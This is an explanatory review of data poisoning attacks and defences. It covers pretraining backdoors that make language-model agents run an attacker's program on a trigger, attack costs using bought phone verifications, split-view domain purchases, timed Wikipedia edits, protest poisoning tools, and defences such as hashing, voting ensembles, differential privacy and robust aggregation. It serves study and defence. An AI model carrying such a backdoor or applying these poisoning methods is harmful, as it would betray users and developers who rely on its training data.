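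In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous backdoor, which made a model run a program supplied by the attacker when a trigger appeared. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters to carry out tasks by typing commands on a computer. They poisoned the pretraining data but kept every later training stage clean.

One trigger was a string of unusual characters. The other was an ordinary file path containing a company's name, which a user's own request could include. Hu and colleagues gave the model 32 attempts at each task and counted the attack as successful if any attempt ran the attacker's program. With 0.1 percent of the pretraining tokens poisoned, the final success rates were:

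| Parameters | Unusual characters | Ordinary file path |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 13.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 51.9% |
| 4 billion | 10.5% | 92.7% |

Larger models were clearly more vulnerable here. But all three trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so this experiment, like Zhang and colleagues', can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the training data.

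The rates depended heavily on the content of the documents. Those in the table come from documents that stated the link between trigger and command as a fact. Documents that imitated conversations with the backdoored model achieved a rate of only 3.2 percent with the file path in the largest model.

Hu and colleagues also tested smaller amounts of poison in the 4 billion parameter model, using the trigger with unusual characters. In a single run at each level, success fell from 20 percent with about 500,000 poisoned documents to 1.4 percent with 2,500, even though the model had 32 chances per task. Those 2,500 documents were still ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed for gibberish. A harmful action that has to survive later training therefore seems to require far more poison than gibberish measured straight after pretraining.

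In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean training on human preferences disabled a backdoor planted earlier in fine-tuning, but the same kind of training barely affected the backdoors in Hu and colleagues' work. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) supports the finding that larger models are easier to poison. When researchers trained a small add-on instead of the whole model, a model with 7 billion parameters needed fewer poisoned examples than one with 1.5 billion. However, they ran each poisoned setting on the larger model only one to three times.

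### Limits of the evidence

The 13 billion parameter models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and the 2026 experiments that pretrained models from scratch stopped at 4 billion. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the near-constant number of poisoned documents holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. Researchers can test for gibberish and language switching during pretraining, which makes both well suited to measuring how a backdoor develops, but an attacker would probably want a more useful behaviour.

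In the pretraining experiments, the researchers also put the poisoned documents directly into the training data, bypassing the filters that a commercial developer might use. Souly and colleagues did test a commercial model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, but they uploaded the poisoned examples themselves through its fine-tuning service. Preparing web text for training might remove random gibberish. Graf and colleagues found that having a language model rewrite documents before training removed this kind of poison but preserved about two thirds of the false claims they tested.

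Anthropic argues that attackers' main obstacle has always been getting their text into a training set, rather than the exact number of documents. An attacker who could guarantee that one web page would be included could make that page longer.

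## What it costs an attacker to get false data in

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers put the false data in place themselves. A real attacker has to get it past a registration page, or onto a website that a developer will later collect, and this usually costs money. A rough estimate is

$$\text{cost}=\left\lceil\frac{N}{m}\right\rceil p+A+qL$$

Here *N* is the number of false observations the attack needs, and *m* is the number that one identity can send before the system ignores it. Dividing *N* by *m* and rounding up gives the number of identities needed, each of which costs *p*. *A* is the cost of access, such as equipment or software. The last term is the chance that someone catches the attacker, *q*, multiplied by what the attacker would then lose, *L*.

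*N* depends largely on how the system combines its data. An operator can lower *m* by limiting each account, raise *p* by asking more of new users, and raise *q* by looking for attackers.

### A false jam at market prices

Suppose again that 99 honest phones each send one report and that the map service displays the median of the reports it accepts. An attacker who adds 100 reports of 5 km/h controls the median. To open an account, a user has to enter a code that the service texts to a phone number. The attacker imitates the phones in software, as researchers have done on Waze.

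Suppliers with thousands of SIM cards sell these verifications one at a time. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices for the year to July 2025, which were $0.10 in the UK, $0.26 in the US and $4.93 in Japan. The accounts for the attack would then cost:

| Reports accepted per account | Accounts needed | UK | US | Japan |
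|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1 | $0.10 | $0.26 | $4.93 |
| 10 | 10 | $1.00 | $2.60 | $49.30 |
| 1 | 100 | $10 | $26 | $493 |

Limiting each account to one report makes the attack a hundred times more expensive, but the attack still costs only $26 in the US. The same limit is far more effective in Japan, where expensive SIM cards and photo ID rules keep prices high.

Some purchases fail. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, 21 percent of attempts worked with one big supplier and more than 90 percent with another. If the attacker also has to pay for failed attempts, the $26 rises to about $124 with the first supplier and less than $29 with the second.

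Being caught may also cost the attacker little. If the service closes the false accounts every day and does nothing else, the attacker can keep the jam on the map for $26 a day, or $780 a month. Access could easily cost more than the accounts, especially for someone who can't write the software and has to buy phones.

### The market for false identities

The prices come from the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index. According to *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), the index tracks the daily price of text-message verifications for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. The global averages for some well-known platforms were:

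| Platform | Price per verification |
|---|---|
| X, Instagram | $0.10 |
| TikTok, LinkedIn | $0.11 |
| Amazon | $0.12 |
| Telegram | $0.89 |
| WhatsApp | $1.02 |

The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025) puts the typical price below 30 US cents, while a page describing the Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index puts it at about 50 cents. Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the research, called the costs "absolutely trivial".

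These prices are so low partly because a supplier can use one SIM card on hundreds of platforms. Sales for popular apps such as Facebook and Telegram cover the price of the card, and anything the supplier earns from other platforms is profit. A small map service therefore can't count on the price of a SIM card to keep attackers out.

The type of number also matters. Virtual numbers are cheap, but they often carry information that identifies the company behind them, and many platforms block them. Numbers from ordinary SIM cards are much harder to tell apart from those of real customers. The Cambridge researchers attribute much of the difference between their two suppliers to this.

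Telegram and WhatsApp show users' phone numbers, so someone who wants to influence an election through these apps needs local numbers to avoid standing out. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, account prices rose by an average of 12 percent on Telegram and 15 percent on WhatsApp. The researchers found no such link between elections and prices on Facebook or Instagram, where a foreign account can go unnoticed. The increases suggest that demand affects prices, but not enough to deter a buyer who pays about a dollar per account.

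Activity can be even cheaper than accounts. The index's description cites research from 2022 and 2023 in which €10 bought 90,000 views, 10,000 likes or 200 comments. A comment therefore cost five cents, less than a new account on any platform in the table, presumably because sellers reuse accounts. A false product review is similar to a comment, but it would cost more on a site that accepts reviews only from people who have bought the product.

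Accounts with a good reputation are priced higher. DomainTools' *Account Farmers and Sellers* describes a shop that asks between £5 and €300 for Google advertising accounts it promotes as highly trusted. Another sells TikTok accounts that already have 1,000 followers or have passed China's identity check. These are asking prices for particular kinds of account, but they suggest that giving new accounts little weight can raise an attacker's costs much more than a text-message check does.

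Laws can raise costs too. In April 2025 the UK became the first European country to pass a law against SIM farms, the banks of SIM cards used in this trade. In September 2025, after Russia banned registration on someone else's behalf, suppliers stopped selling verifications with Russian numbers, but those operating from Russia kept selling numbers from other countries.

### Buying the web addresses in a training set

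Some training data are much cheaper to poison than an account-based system. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined image collections that publishers distribute as lists of web addresses in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. LAION-400M, for example, lists about 408 million images, each with a caption. Copying the images themselves would take a lot of storage and could raise privacy and copyright problems, so each developer who uses the list downloads their own copy.

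The publisher may have checked an address years earlier. If its owner has since stopped paying for the domain name, anyone can buy it and put a different image at the same address. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the publisher and the developer see different images. The attacker can't change the captions, because they are part of the list.

The researchers looked up every domain in ten datasets and checked which of the expired ones were for sale. An attacker could control at least 0.01 percent of each dataset for no more than $60 a year. For LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images at roughly 0.15 cents each. In the cost formula, a domain name corresponds to an identity, and *m* is the number of images listed at that domain. No one limits that number, so the attacker can start with the domains that have the most images per dollar.

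Older lists were generally more exposed because more of their domains had expired. For $1,000, an attacker could control at least 0.05 percent of LAION-400M and 0.61 percent of FaceScrub, an older collection of celebrity faces. Even on the day COYO-700M was released, $1,000 would have bought control of 0.1 percent of it, because some domains had lapsed during the nearly one year its publisher spent collecting it.

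The attack reaches only developers who download the images after the attacker buys the domains. To find out whether anyone still did, Carlini and colleagues bought six domains from each dataset, recorded the requests they received, and answered each with an error message instead of an image. They counted a download only if one network address requested at least 90 percent of the images on the domains they owned and made few other requests. For one dataset with 3.3 million images, this strict test reduced 2,401 network addresses a month to 64. The researchers still counted more than 800 downloads in six months that they could have poisoned.

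The researchers tested the attack by training their own model on an altered local copy of LAION-400M. For each test, they chose 1,000 images whose captions contained a word such as "apple", from domains that cost less than $1,000 in total, and replaced them all with one unrelated picture. The aim was to make the model classify that picture as an apple. This worked for six of the ten pictures they tried, although each set of 1,000 images made up only 0.00025 percent of the data. A similar attack made an image filter label harmless pictures as sexual content in 90 percent of cases.

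Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that someone had already done this. They searched for domains that had changed hands since a dataset's release and now served different images. They found one in the 3.3-million-image collection, and its new owner was showing adverts. They found no malicious case in LAION-400M, although they examined only a few thousand of the millions of domains whose images had changed.

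### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

Many language models train on Wikipedia, which anyone can edit. Developers download snapshots of the site, which Wikipedia was producing twice a month at the time of the study. Volunteers usually remove vandalism quickly, but a false edit that is online when the snapshot process copies its page stays in that snapshot, even if a volunteer reverses it minutes later.

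The process copied articles in a fixed order and at a steady pace, so Carlini and colleagues could predict when it would reach a given article, usually to within about 30 minutes. About a third of reversals took longer than an hour. From these two findings, they estimated that an attacker could get false edits into 6.5 percent of English articles. In the other languages they studied, the figure ranged from 0.95 to 25.3 percent, and it was higher than the English figure in 22 of 35. Smaller editions take less time to copy, which makes the timing easier to predict.

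Editing Wikipedia is free, so the constraints on this attack are rate limits and bans. Carlini and colleagues left these out of their calculation and consider such large-scale poisoning unlikely in practice. They did not edit any articles, and they assumed that the attacker tries each article only once, though someone interested in a few particular articles could try repeatedly.

### What the fixes cost

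Publishers can stop split-view poisoning by adding a cryptographic hash to each address in the list. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and any change to the file produces a different code. The developer's software recalculates the hash after each download and discards the image if the result doesn't match the published hash.

Checking hashes also rejects images that websites have changed for harmless reasons, such as resizing. Of the 3.3 million images in the collection with a complete original copy, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. The check would therefore throw away 62 percent of the images still available. A perceptual hash, which ignores small changes, would keep more of them, but an attacker can design a false image to match it.

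The maintainers of six datasets, including LAION-400M, began to publish hashes after Carlini and colleagues contacted them. LAION (2024), the non-profit organisation behind several of these datasets, used hashes it had computed in early 2023 for a revised list of 5.5 billion images. It could also compare the hashes with lists from child protection organisations and remove links to suspected abuse images without opening the images.

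Publishing hashes helps only if developers check them. Carlini and colleagues added a check to img2dataset, the most popular download program, which accounted for about three quarters of the requests they recorded. But a copy of its documentation lists computing hashes as the default and checking them as a separate option. Three large datasets that came out after the first version of their paper had no hashes.

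The reviewers who accepted the paper for a security conference objected that the attack works only where hashing, a standard protection, is missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that it was missing from every large dataset released in the previous decade. Both points seem fair. The attack revealed no flaw in hashing, but its practical importance depends on how many people use hashes, and they have a strong reason not to, because using them can mean losing more than half of a dataset.

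For Wikipedia, the researchers proposed two changes. Copying articles in a random order over 24 hours would keep an attacker from knowing when to edit. Since a false edit lasted 2.5 hours on average, they estimated that this would protect 89.5 percent of articles, provided the attacker didn't use more accounts to put the edit back. Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot for a day and apply any corrections that trusted moderators made in the meantime. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50 to 90 percent.

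Waiting makes the snapshot slightly less current and works less well for articles and languages with few active moderators. Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, but Carlini and colleagues report no change to the snapshots. These fixes also don't solve the problem for general collections of web pages, which have no trusted original to compare with and no moderators.

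### Attacks outside the laboratory

In the slides for a talk about this work, *Poisoning web-scale training datasets is practical*, Carlini (2023) counted about 6,000 papers on attacks against machine learning but "almost no 'real' attacks". The known incidents also differ in how much they reveal about what a system learned.

Microsoft's chatbot Tay became abusive in public in 2016, but it is hard to tell how much of this behaviour it had learned. A chatbot can repeat abusive phrases on request without any lasting change, and only tests with new users could distinguish this repetition from learning.

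Bursztein's account shows that spammers tried to mislead Gmail's filter, but not how much spam got through as a result. To measure that, Google would have needed to compare the filter's errors before and after each attempt.

The evidence for Simon Weckert's handcart is better, because his video shows streets turning red on Google Maps as he walked along them. Google did not dispute it. According to Android Authority, the company answered press questions with a joke about travelling by "car or cart or camel" and did not contact Weckert directly. A spokesperson told CarAdvice that traffic data came from several kinds of source, including people's phones and contributions from users. Google Maps could distinguish cars from motorcycles in countries including India, Indonesia and Egypt, the spokesperson said, but had not managed to do the same for handcarts.

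A red street on the map does not show how many drivers took another route. It is also unclear whether the handcart affected the historical patterns that Google Maps stores for each road or only the live map.

His method shows that access can cost far more than an account. At the US average, 99 verifications would cost about $26. If second-hand phones cost $30 each, 99 of them would cost $2,970, before the SIM cards. He could reuse the phones on the next street, though, so the cost per false jam would fall each time.

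The Pravda network is a group of pro-Russian websites that publishes large numbers of articles. Critics suspect that it does so partly to influence chatbots, and people disagree about whether it has succeeded. A chatbot may repeat one of the network's claims because its model learned the claim in training, or because it searched the web and found few other pages on the subject. To show that training was responsible, researchers would have to switch off web search and, ideally, compare the model with one trained without the network's articles.

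In *Poisoning AI Training Data*, Schneier quotes a reporter who spent 20 minutes writing a false web page about hot-dog-eating journalists and found chatbots repeating it less than 24 hours later. The title refers to training data, but the chatbots almost certainly found the page through search, because developers rarely train and release a new model within a day.

### Poisoning as protest

Some people poison training data openly, as a protest against companies that collect their work without permission. Nightshade, a tool for artists, makes small changes to an image so that a model trained on it learns the wrong association. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that people downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in its first five days. The paper also cites research in which fewer than 100 altered images were enough to corrupt what the image generator Stable Diffusion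 XL produced for a particular prompt.

In that experiment, the researchers controlled the training. Later studies found that this kind of protection weakens when developers adapt their training or simply enlarge the images first. The number of downloads is evidence of interest, but it does not show that any commercial model has changed.

Poison Fountain, which appeared in January 2026, supplies text and code that look normal but contain deliberate mistakes. According to Red Hot Cyber, its organisers ask website owners to add links that lead AI companies' crawlers (programs that collect web pages) to this material. The organisers cite Anthropic's finding that a small number of documents can affect a model.

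Zhang and colleagues found mistakes in 66.5 percent of Poison Fountain's code samples. When they ran the samples through a published set of filters for training code, 93.6 percent passed, compared with 95.0 percent of real code. The filters checked the code's format but did not test whether it was correct.

The researchers also studied tarpits, which trap crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. Tarpits mainly waste the crawler's time, but their pages can also end up in training data. Only 16.4 percent of the tarpit text passed the filters at first, but a small change in punctuation raised the figure to 91.9 percent.

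Zhang and colleagues found 564 different documents from three of these sites in Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages that many developers use. One tarpit page had also entered FineWeb, a filtered dataset ready for training. This confirms that protesters can get false data into public datasets, but the researchers did not show that any model had learned from it.

The protesters' 564 pages are not directly comparable to the 250 documents that planted a backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. Those documents all taught the model to respond to one trigger in one way, while the protesters' pages contain many unrelated mistakes. Such mistakes are more likely to affect the model's general quality, and that effect depends on the pages' share of the data. In a collection of 155 million documents, about the size used for the largest model in those experiments, 564 pages would make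 up less than 0.0004 percent.

Poisoning is also a small part of the protest. Zhang and colleagues identified the actions against AI that people discussed in 21 Reddit communities that debate AI, and only 4.6 percent involved data poisoning. Many website owners block crawlers instead, and more than a million customers of the internet company Cloudflare had chosen to do so by July 2025. Blocking can increase the poisoned share of a collection, because it removes honest pages while poisoned ones remain. If a quarter of the honest text disappeared, for example, a small poisoned share would rise by about a third.

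## Limiting the influence of each contributor

An operator can limit how much one account changes the system, even though it can't set the market price of false accounts. Researchers have found ways to limit this influence for ratings, trained models and updates that phones send to a server. All of these methods also discard some of the information that honest contributors provide.

### Influence that raters have to earn

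If a recommender gives every new rater full weight, people with no track record can influence its predictions immediately. Resnick and Sami, in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, describe an algorithm called the influence limiter, which gives a new rater almost no weight at first and more later if their ratings turn out to improve predictions.

Take the predictions for one user, Alice. Other people rate a film one after another, and each rating changes the prediction of how much Alice will like it. When Alice rates the film herself, the system can calculate whether each rater moved the prediction towards her opinion or away from it. It keeps a running total for each rater, with improvements as positive numbers and damage as negative ones. Before rater *j*'s next rating takes effect, the system scales it down so that it can't do more damage than

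$$B_j=\frac{c}{n}+\text{(total effect of rater } j \text{ so far)}$$

Here *n* is the number of fake raters the operator wants to withstand, and *c* is the total damage it will tolerate from them.

No rating can do more damage than the current budget *B*<sub>j</sub> allows, so the budget never falls below zero. A rater's net damage is therefore at most *c*/*n*, and *n* fake raters can do at most *c* in total. The proof needs some mild technical assumptions about the attacker's strategy, but none about how many of the other raters are honest.

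To see how fast an honest newcomer gains influence, suppose that a rating at full weight can add at most one unit of error, and that each of the newcomer's ratings would remove half a unit at full weight. The newcomer's weight equals their budget until it reaches 1, so each rating multiplies the budget by 1.5. With *c* = 1 and *n* = 1,000, the budget starts at 0.001, and the newcomer reaches full weight after about 17 ratings. Planning for a million fake raters only doubles this to about 34.

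At full weight, those first 17 ratings would have removed 8.5 units of error, but with the limiter they remove only about one. Resnick and Sami proved that the limiter loses information of order log(*n*/*c*) from each honest rater, and that any equally robust system must lose about as much in the worst case.

Resnick and Sami's proof uses fake raters who rate at random. If ratings are either "like" or "dislike", a random rater agrees with Alice half the time. Out of 1,000 random raters, about one will agree with her ten times in a row, and out of a million, about one will agree 20 times in a row. A system that may face a million fake raters therefore can't put much trust in someone who has agreed with Alice ten times in a row, even if that person is honest. With no limit on the number of fake raters, the system could never trust anyone, so Resnick and Sami conclude that no useful recommender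 can withstand unlimited fake raters.

The limit applies to net damage over all items, so an attacker could rate a hundred films honestly and then use the influence earned to promote one bad film. Alice is hardly worse off overall, because the earlier ratings helped her, but the bad film is still promoted. The limiter also counts only the immediate effect of a rating, which can affect later predictions too. Resnick and Sami left that problem open.

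The method needs someone like Alice, whose own later rating determines who was right. On the hundred-phone road, the service would need a trustworthy later measurement, such as one from a roadside sensor. If it scored phones by how well they agreed with each other, an attacker who controlled most of the phones would determine which reports counted as accurate.

*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* presents a protocol for a related problem, in which users decide whom to deal with. The protocol limits the damage from each malicious user. This limit holds for every group of honest users at once, even if the groups have incompatible tastes, which a filter that trusts only the majority can't guarantee.

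### Separate models that vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data into *k* parts that don't overlap, trains a separate model on each part, and combines their predictions by vote. A hash of each observation's content determines which part it goes into, so an attacker who adds data can't move anyone else's observations to a different part.

Suppose the map service trains 50 models in this way to predict whether a road will be jammed tomorrow morning. Of these, 38 predict "clear" and 12 predict "jammed". A false report affects only one model. At worst, the attacker gains complete control of that model and turns a vote for "clear" into a vote for "jammed", which narrows the gap by two. If *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>2</sub> are the two highest vote counts, the prediction can't change as long as the number of false reports is at most

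$$\left\lfloor\frac{n_1-n_2-t}{2}\right\rfloor$$

where *t* is 0 if the leading answer wins a tie and 1 if it loses. The gap here is 26, and 13 changed votes would produce a tie at 25 each. The certificate is therefore 13 if "clear" wins ties and 12 if "jammed" does.

The certificate holds whatever the false reports contain. The operator can also calculate it from data that an attacker has already poisoned. If no more than 12 of the reports are false, removing them would leave the prediction unchanged. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that such certificates also cover backdoors, provided the trigger wouldn't fool models trained on clean data.

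A certificate for 12 reports offers little protection if one phone can send hundreds, since about 300 reports from one phone would probably reach all 50 models. Assigning data by source solves this problem. *FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) hashes each contributor's user ID instead of each observation, so everything from one phone goes to the same model. The phone then controls at most one vote, however many reports it sends, and the same calculation gives a certificate for 12 or 13 phones. Cao and colleagues also proved that no method of this kind can guarantee more without assumptions about how the models learn.

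They tested this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, spread over 1,000 simulated devices in 500 groups. Even if 100 of the devices were malicious, the vote was guaranteed to classify at least 81 percent of the test images correctly.

Voting lowers accuracy because each model learns from only a fraction of the data. The table shows Levine and Feizi's results when the hash assigned individual images. The last column gives the number of images an attacker could add or remove while at least half of the test images kept a guaranteed correct answer.

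| Training images | Models | Accuracy without an attack | Images added or removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| 50,000 small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| | 1,000 | 44.5% | – |
| 39,209 traffic signs | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |

A certificate can't exceed half the number of models, so adding models raises the limit. This helps with digits, which are easy to learn from a few examples. For photographs, going from 50 models to 250 cuts each model's training set from 1,000 images to about 200, and the models' predictions then differ so often that the certificates shrink.

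*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that this limit applies to every defence, not just voting. Under this conjecture, if a learner needs at least *m* clean examples to get a prediction right, a dataset of *N* examples can tolerate only about *N*/*m* poisoned ones. If the conjecture is true, voting among models that learn as efficiently as possible is within a constant factor of the best defence, and large improvements would have to come from models that need less data.

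Levine and Feizi show that if the attacker can change labels but not images, all the models can safely train on the full set of unlabelled images first, and then need far fewer labels. With 1,000 models, accuracy on the photographs rose to 89.0 percent, and the predictions for half of the test images could withstand 392 wrong labels.

### Later work on voting

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) obtains larger certificates by splitting the data into smaller parts and using each part in several models. Bagging, a related method, trains the models on random samples that may overlap, and its guarantee holds with high probability.

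The basic certificate assumes that one false observation is enough to change a model's vote, which is usually too pessimistic. For attacks that change labels, *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) accounts for how many changes each model can withstand. If changing any one model's vote took three wrong labels, changing 13 votes in the road example would take 39. With robust models, splitting the data into a few large parts gave stronger guarantees than splitting it into many small ones, and training took much less computation. The experiments used very wide neural networks, for which the calculation is exact. Equally good certificates for ordinary networks do not yet exist.

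*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) applies voting to language models, with 20 models voting on every token. In one test, the attacker poisoned 10 percent of the human preference data to make a small model insert a chosen subject into its answers. When the subject was Donald Trump, the attack worked 35.7 percent of the time on a single model and 1.49 percent of the time on the 20 models together. When it was Starbucks, the rates were 24.3 and 1.56 percent.

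No certificate explains this result, because poisoned examples scattered over 10 percent of the data would have reached all 20 models. The reason may be that each model saw the same share of poisoned examples but only a twentieth as many. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 documents planted a backdoor and 100 did not. If those 250 documents were split among 20 models, each would get about 12, which might be too few for any model to learn the backdoor. But each model would also have only a twentieth of the clean text, and the developer would have to run all 20 for every answer.

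### Recommenders that learn from random groups

*PORE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) builds a recommender that works by voting. It trains a recommender on each of many random groups of users, then shows a user the items that these recommenders suggest most often. PORE guarantees that at least *r* of a user's top *N* recommendations will stay in the list if an attacker adds up to *e* fake users. The guarantee holds whatever ratings the fake users give, even if the attacker knows the algorithm and all the genuine ratings.

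The guarantee is possible because a small random group of users often contains no fake ones. One of the datasets had 943 users, and each recommender learned from 200 of them. One fake user would leave about 79 percent of such groups clean, three would leave about half, and ten would leave only 9 percent. With smaller groups, the guarantee holds against more fake users, but it is weaker when there are only a few.

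Without an attack, PORE was about as accurate as an ordinary recommender. For the 943 users, 33.3 percent of its top ten suggestions were films the user had rated in the test data, compared with 33.1 percent for a single recommender trained on all users' data. On a larger dataset of 6,040 users, the figures were 26.3 and 27.0 percent. PORE's main drawback is the amount of computing it needs, since Jia and colleagues trained 100,000 recommenders in most tests. Far fewer would give equally good suggestions, and the rest only make the certificates stronger.

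PORE's guarantee covers the quality of the whole list. If seven of ten films are certain to stay, an attacker who wants to promote one film could still get it into one of the other three places. Jia and colleagues therefore claim protection only against attacks on general quality. Their calculation also starts from clean ratings, which an operator who suspects an attack may not have.

### Differential privacy

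Differential privacy began as a way to publish results without revealing much about any one person in the data. It does this by limiting how much one person's data can affect the result, and the same limit applies to someone who sends false data. A randomised algorithm *M* is differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one contributor's data, and any set of outcomes *S*,

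$$\Pr[M(D')\in S]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D)\in S]$$

In this formula, *ε* is a setting that the operator chooses, not a poisoned share, and lower values give stronger protection. Changing one contributor's data multiplies the limit by *e*<sup>ε</sup>, so the limit for an attacker with *k* contributors is *e*<sup>kε</sup>.

With *ε* = 0.1, one contributor can raise the probability of an outcome by a factor of at most 1.105, or about 10 percent. Ten contributors can raise it by a factor of at most *e*<sup>1</sup>, or about 2.72. If the map service had a 1 percent chance of showing a false jam, ten phones could raise that to at most 2.7 percent. With 46 phones the limit rises to 99 percent, which offers almost no protection.

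The usual method is to limit the range of each contribution and add random noise to the result. Suppose the service averages the speeds from a hundred phones and replaces any speed outside 0 to 100 km/h with the nearest allowed value. One phone can then change the average by at most 1 km/h. To achieve *ε* = 0.1, the service can add noise from a Laplace distribution (a bell-like curve with a sharp peak) with a scale of 1/0.1, or 10 km/h. Ten false phones can still shift the average by up to 10 km/h, but a shift of that size is hard to distinguish from the noise.

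The noise has a standard deviation of about 14 km/h, which would make the map nearly useless to drivers. With 10,000 phones, each phone has a hundredth of the influence, and the standard deviation falls to 0.14 km/h. Differential privacy therefore barely reduces the map's accuracy on a busy motorway but greatly reduces it on a quiet road, where false reports already do the most harm.

The operator also has to apply the protection to each contributor rather than to each observation. If *ε* = 0.1 applies to each report and one phone sends a hundred reports, the limit for that phone is *e*<sup>10</sup>, or about 22,000. Many machine learning systems use a looser definition that adds a small probability to the right-hand side, and this added term also grows with the number of false contributors.

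### Combining updates from many devices

In federated learning, the training data stay on people's devices. A server sends the current model to some of the devices, each one trains it on its own data and sends back an update, and the server averages the updates. Google uses this to improve word suggestions on its phone keyboard, Gboard. The server never sees the data, so it can't check them. An attacker who has taken over a device can skip the training and send any update, and one huge update is enough to ruin a plain average.

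Researchers have proposed several replacements for the average:

- The coordinate-wise median takes a separate median for each of the model's parameters, and the trimmed mean likewise trims and averages each parameter on its own.
- Krum compares whole updates. It adds up the squared distances from each update to its nearest neighbours and keeps only the update with the lowest total. Multi-Krum keeps several and averages them.
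- Norm bounding shrinks any update that is longer than a fixed limit, then takes the average.

Attackers can get past these rules by staying within the normal variation between devices. An attack called Little Is Enough starts from the average honest update and shifts every parameter by *z* standard deviations. If the model has *d* parameters that vary independently with standard deviation *σ*, an honest update typically lies *σ*√*d* from the average, and the false one lies *zσ*√*d* from it. With *z* = 0.5, the false update is twice as close to the average as an honest one, so Krum may well choose it. The attacker's deviations add up over many rounds because they all point the same way, while honest deviations point in all directions and mostly cancel out.

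In stronger attacks, the attacker chooses a harmful direction and searches for the largest step that the server's rule accepts. Cao and colleagues add that even when these rules limit how far an attacker can move the parameters, they do not guarantee that any particular prediction stays the same.

### How many devices can an attacker control?

*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) makes these attacks look much less alarming. Earlier studies usually assumed that the attacker controlled 20 to 50 percent of the devices. Gboard has about a billion installations, so controlling 25 percent would take 250 million phones, which would cost more than $6 billion at the paper's estimate of about $25 per phone. Based on surveys and discussions with experts, Shejwalkar and colleagues consider it realistic for an attacker to feed false data to 0.1 percent of devices,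 or to take full control of 0.01 percent.

At those levels, no attack they tried lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point if the server used norm bounding, Multi-Krum or a trimmed mean. They also ran the strongest attacks for 5,000 rounds with the attacker fully controlling 0.1 percent of devices. These attacks had no effect on Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, and lowered accuracy by less than five points with norm bounding.

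Sampling explains much of this. If a server picks 50 devices per round and 0.01 percent of all devices are compromised, only about one round in 200 includes a compromised device. In the other rounds, updates from uncompromised devices can repair the damage.

The results for plain averaging are mixed, although the paper concludes that it is highly robust. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, false data lowered accuracy from 86.6 to 85.1 percent and false updates lowered it to 82.9 percent. On the Purchase dataset, false updates lowered accuracy by nine points. On a handwriting dataset, the loss from false updates is ten points in the paper's introduction but about two in its results section.

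Limiting how much data each device may contribute also worked against false data. On the photographs and handwriting, attacks did negligible harm when up to 1 percent of devices were compromised, even if each compromised device used a thousand times as much data as an average device.

Shejwalkar and colleagues also compared what the rules cost when nobody attacks. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 devices that held different kinds of data:

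| Rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain average, norm bounding or trimmed mean | 86.6% |
| Multi-Krum | 86.2% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 84.2% |
| Voting models with certificates | 74.2% |
| Krum | 46.9% |

Krum does so badly because it uses only one device's update per round. Multi-Krum avoids this, but has to compare every pair of updates, which is about 12.5 million comparisons for a round of 5,000 devices. Norm bounding takes almost no computation, and it seems the obvious choice for a large service that needs to protect its general accuracy.

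The case for simple defences is weaker for backdoors, which Shejwalkar and colleagues left out. Little honest data contains a rare trigger, so a small share of false updates may be enough to plant a backdoor. *SoK* (2025), a benchmark of attacks and defences in federated learning, cites both *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* and *Attack of the Tails: Yes, You Really Can Backdoor Federated Learning*.

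### Every limit is per identity

An attacker who can't do much with one account can open more. Fourteen phones could be enough to change the prediction in the vote of 38 to 12, even if "clear" wins ties. If each phone needs only an account with a verified US number, which costs $0.26 on average, the attacker pays $3.64. The 46 accounts that exhaust the differential privacy guarantee cost about $12. An influence limiter set up for 1,000 fake raters allows ten times the intended damage if 10,000 arrive, and those cost $2,600. Planning for more reduces honest raters' influence only in proportion to the logarithm of *n*, but the operator has to choose *n* in advance.

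Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the service keeps false identities out. They argue that if an attacker can run millions of fake accounts, the provider should improve its device checks before it uses federated learning. Cao and colleagues note that one powerful computer can simulate many smartphones. The estimate of $25 per device therefore holds only if the server can tell a real phone from a simulated one.

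## Telling independent sources from copies

A limit per account restrains an attacker only if the system can determine whether two accounts belong to different people. Douceur (2002) argued in *The Sybil Attack* that a large system can't do this on its own, because all it receives from strangers is messages, and one person can send messages under any number of names. To distinguish between people, the system can rely on a trusted authority or set a task that one person alone could not complete.

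### Why tests of resources fall short

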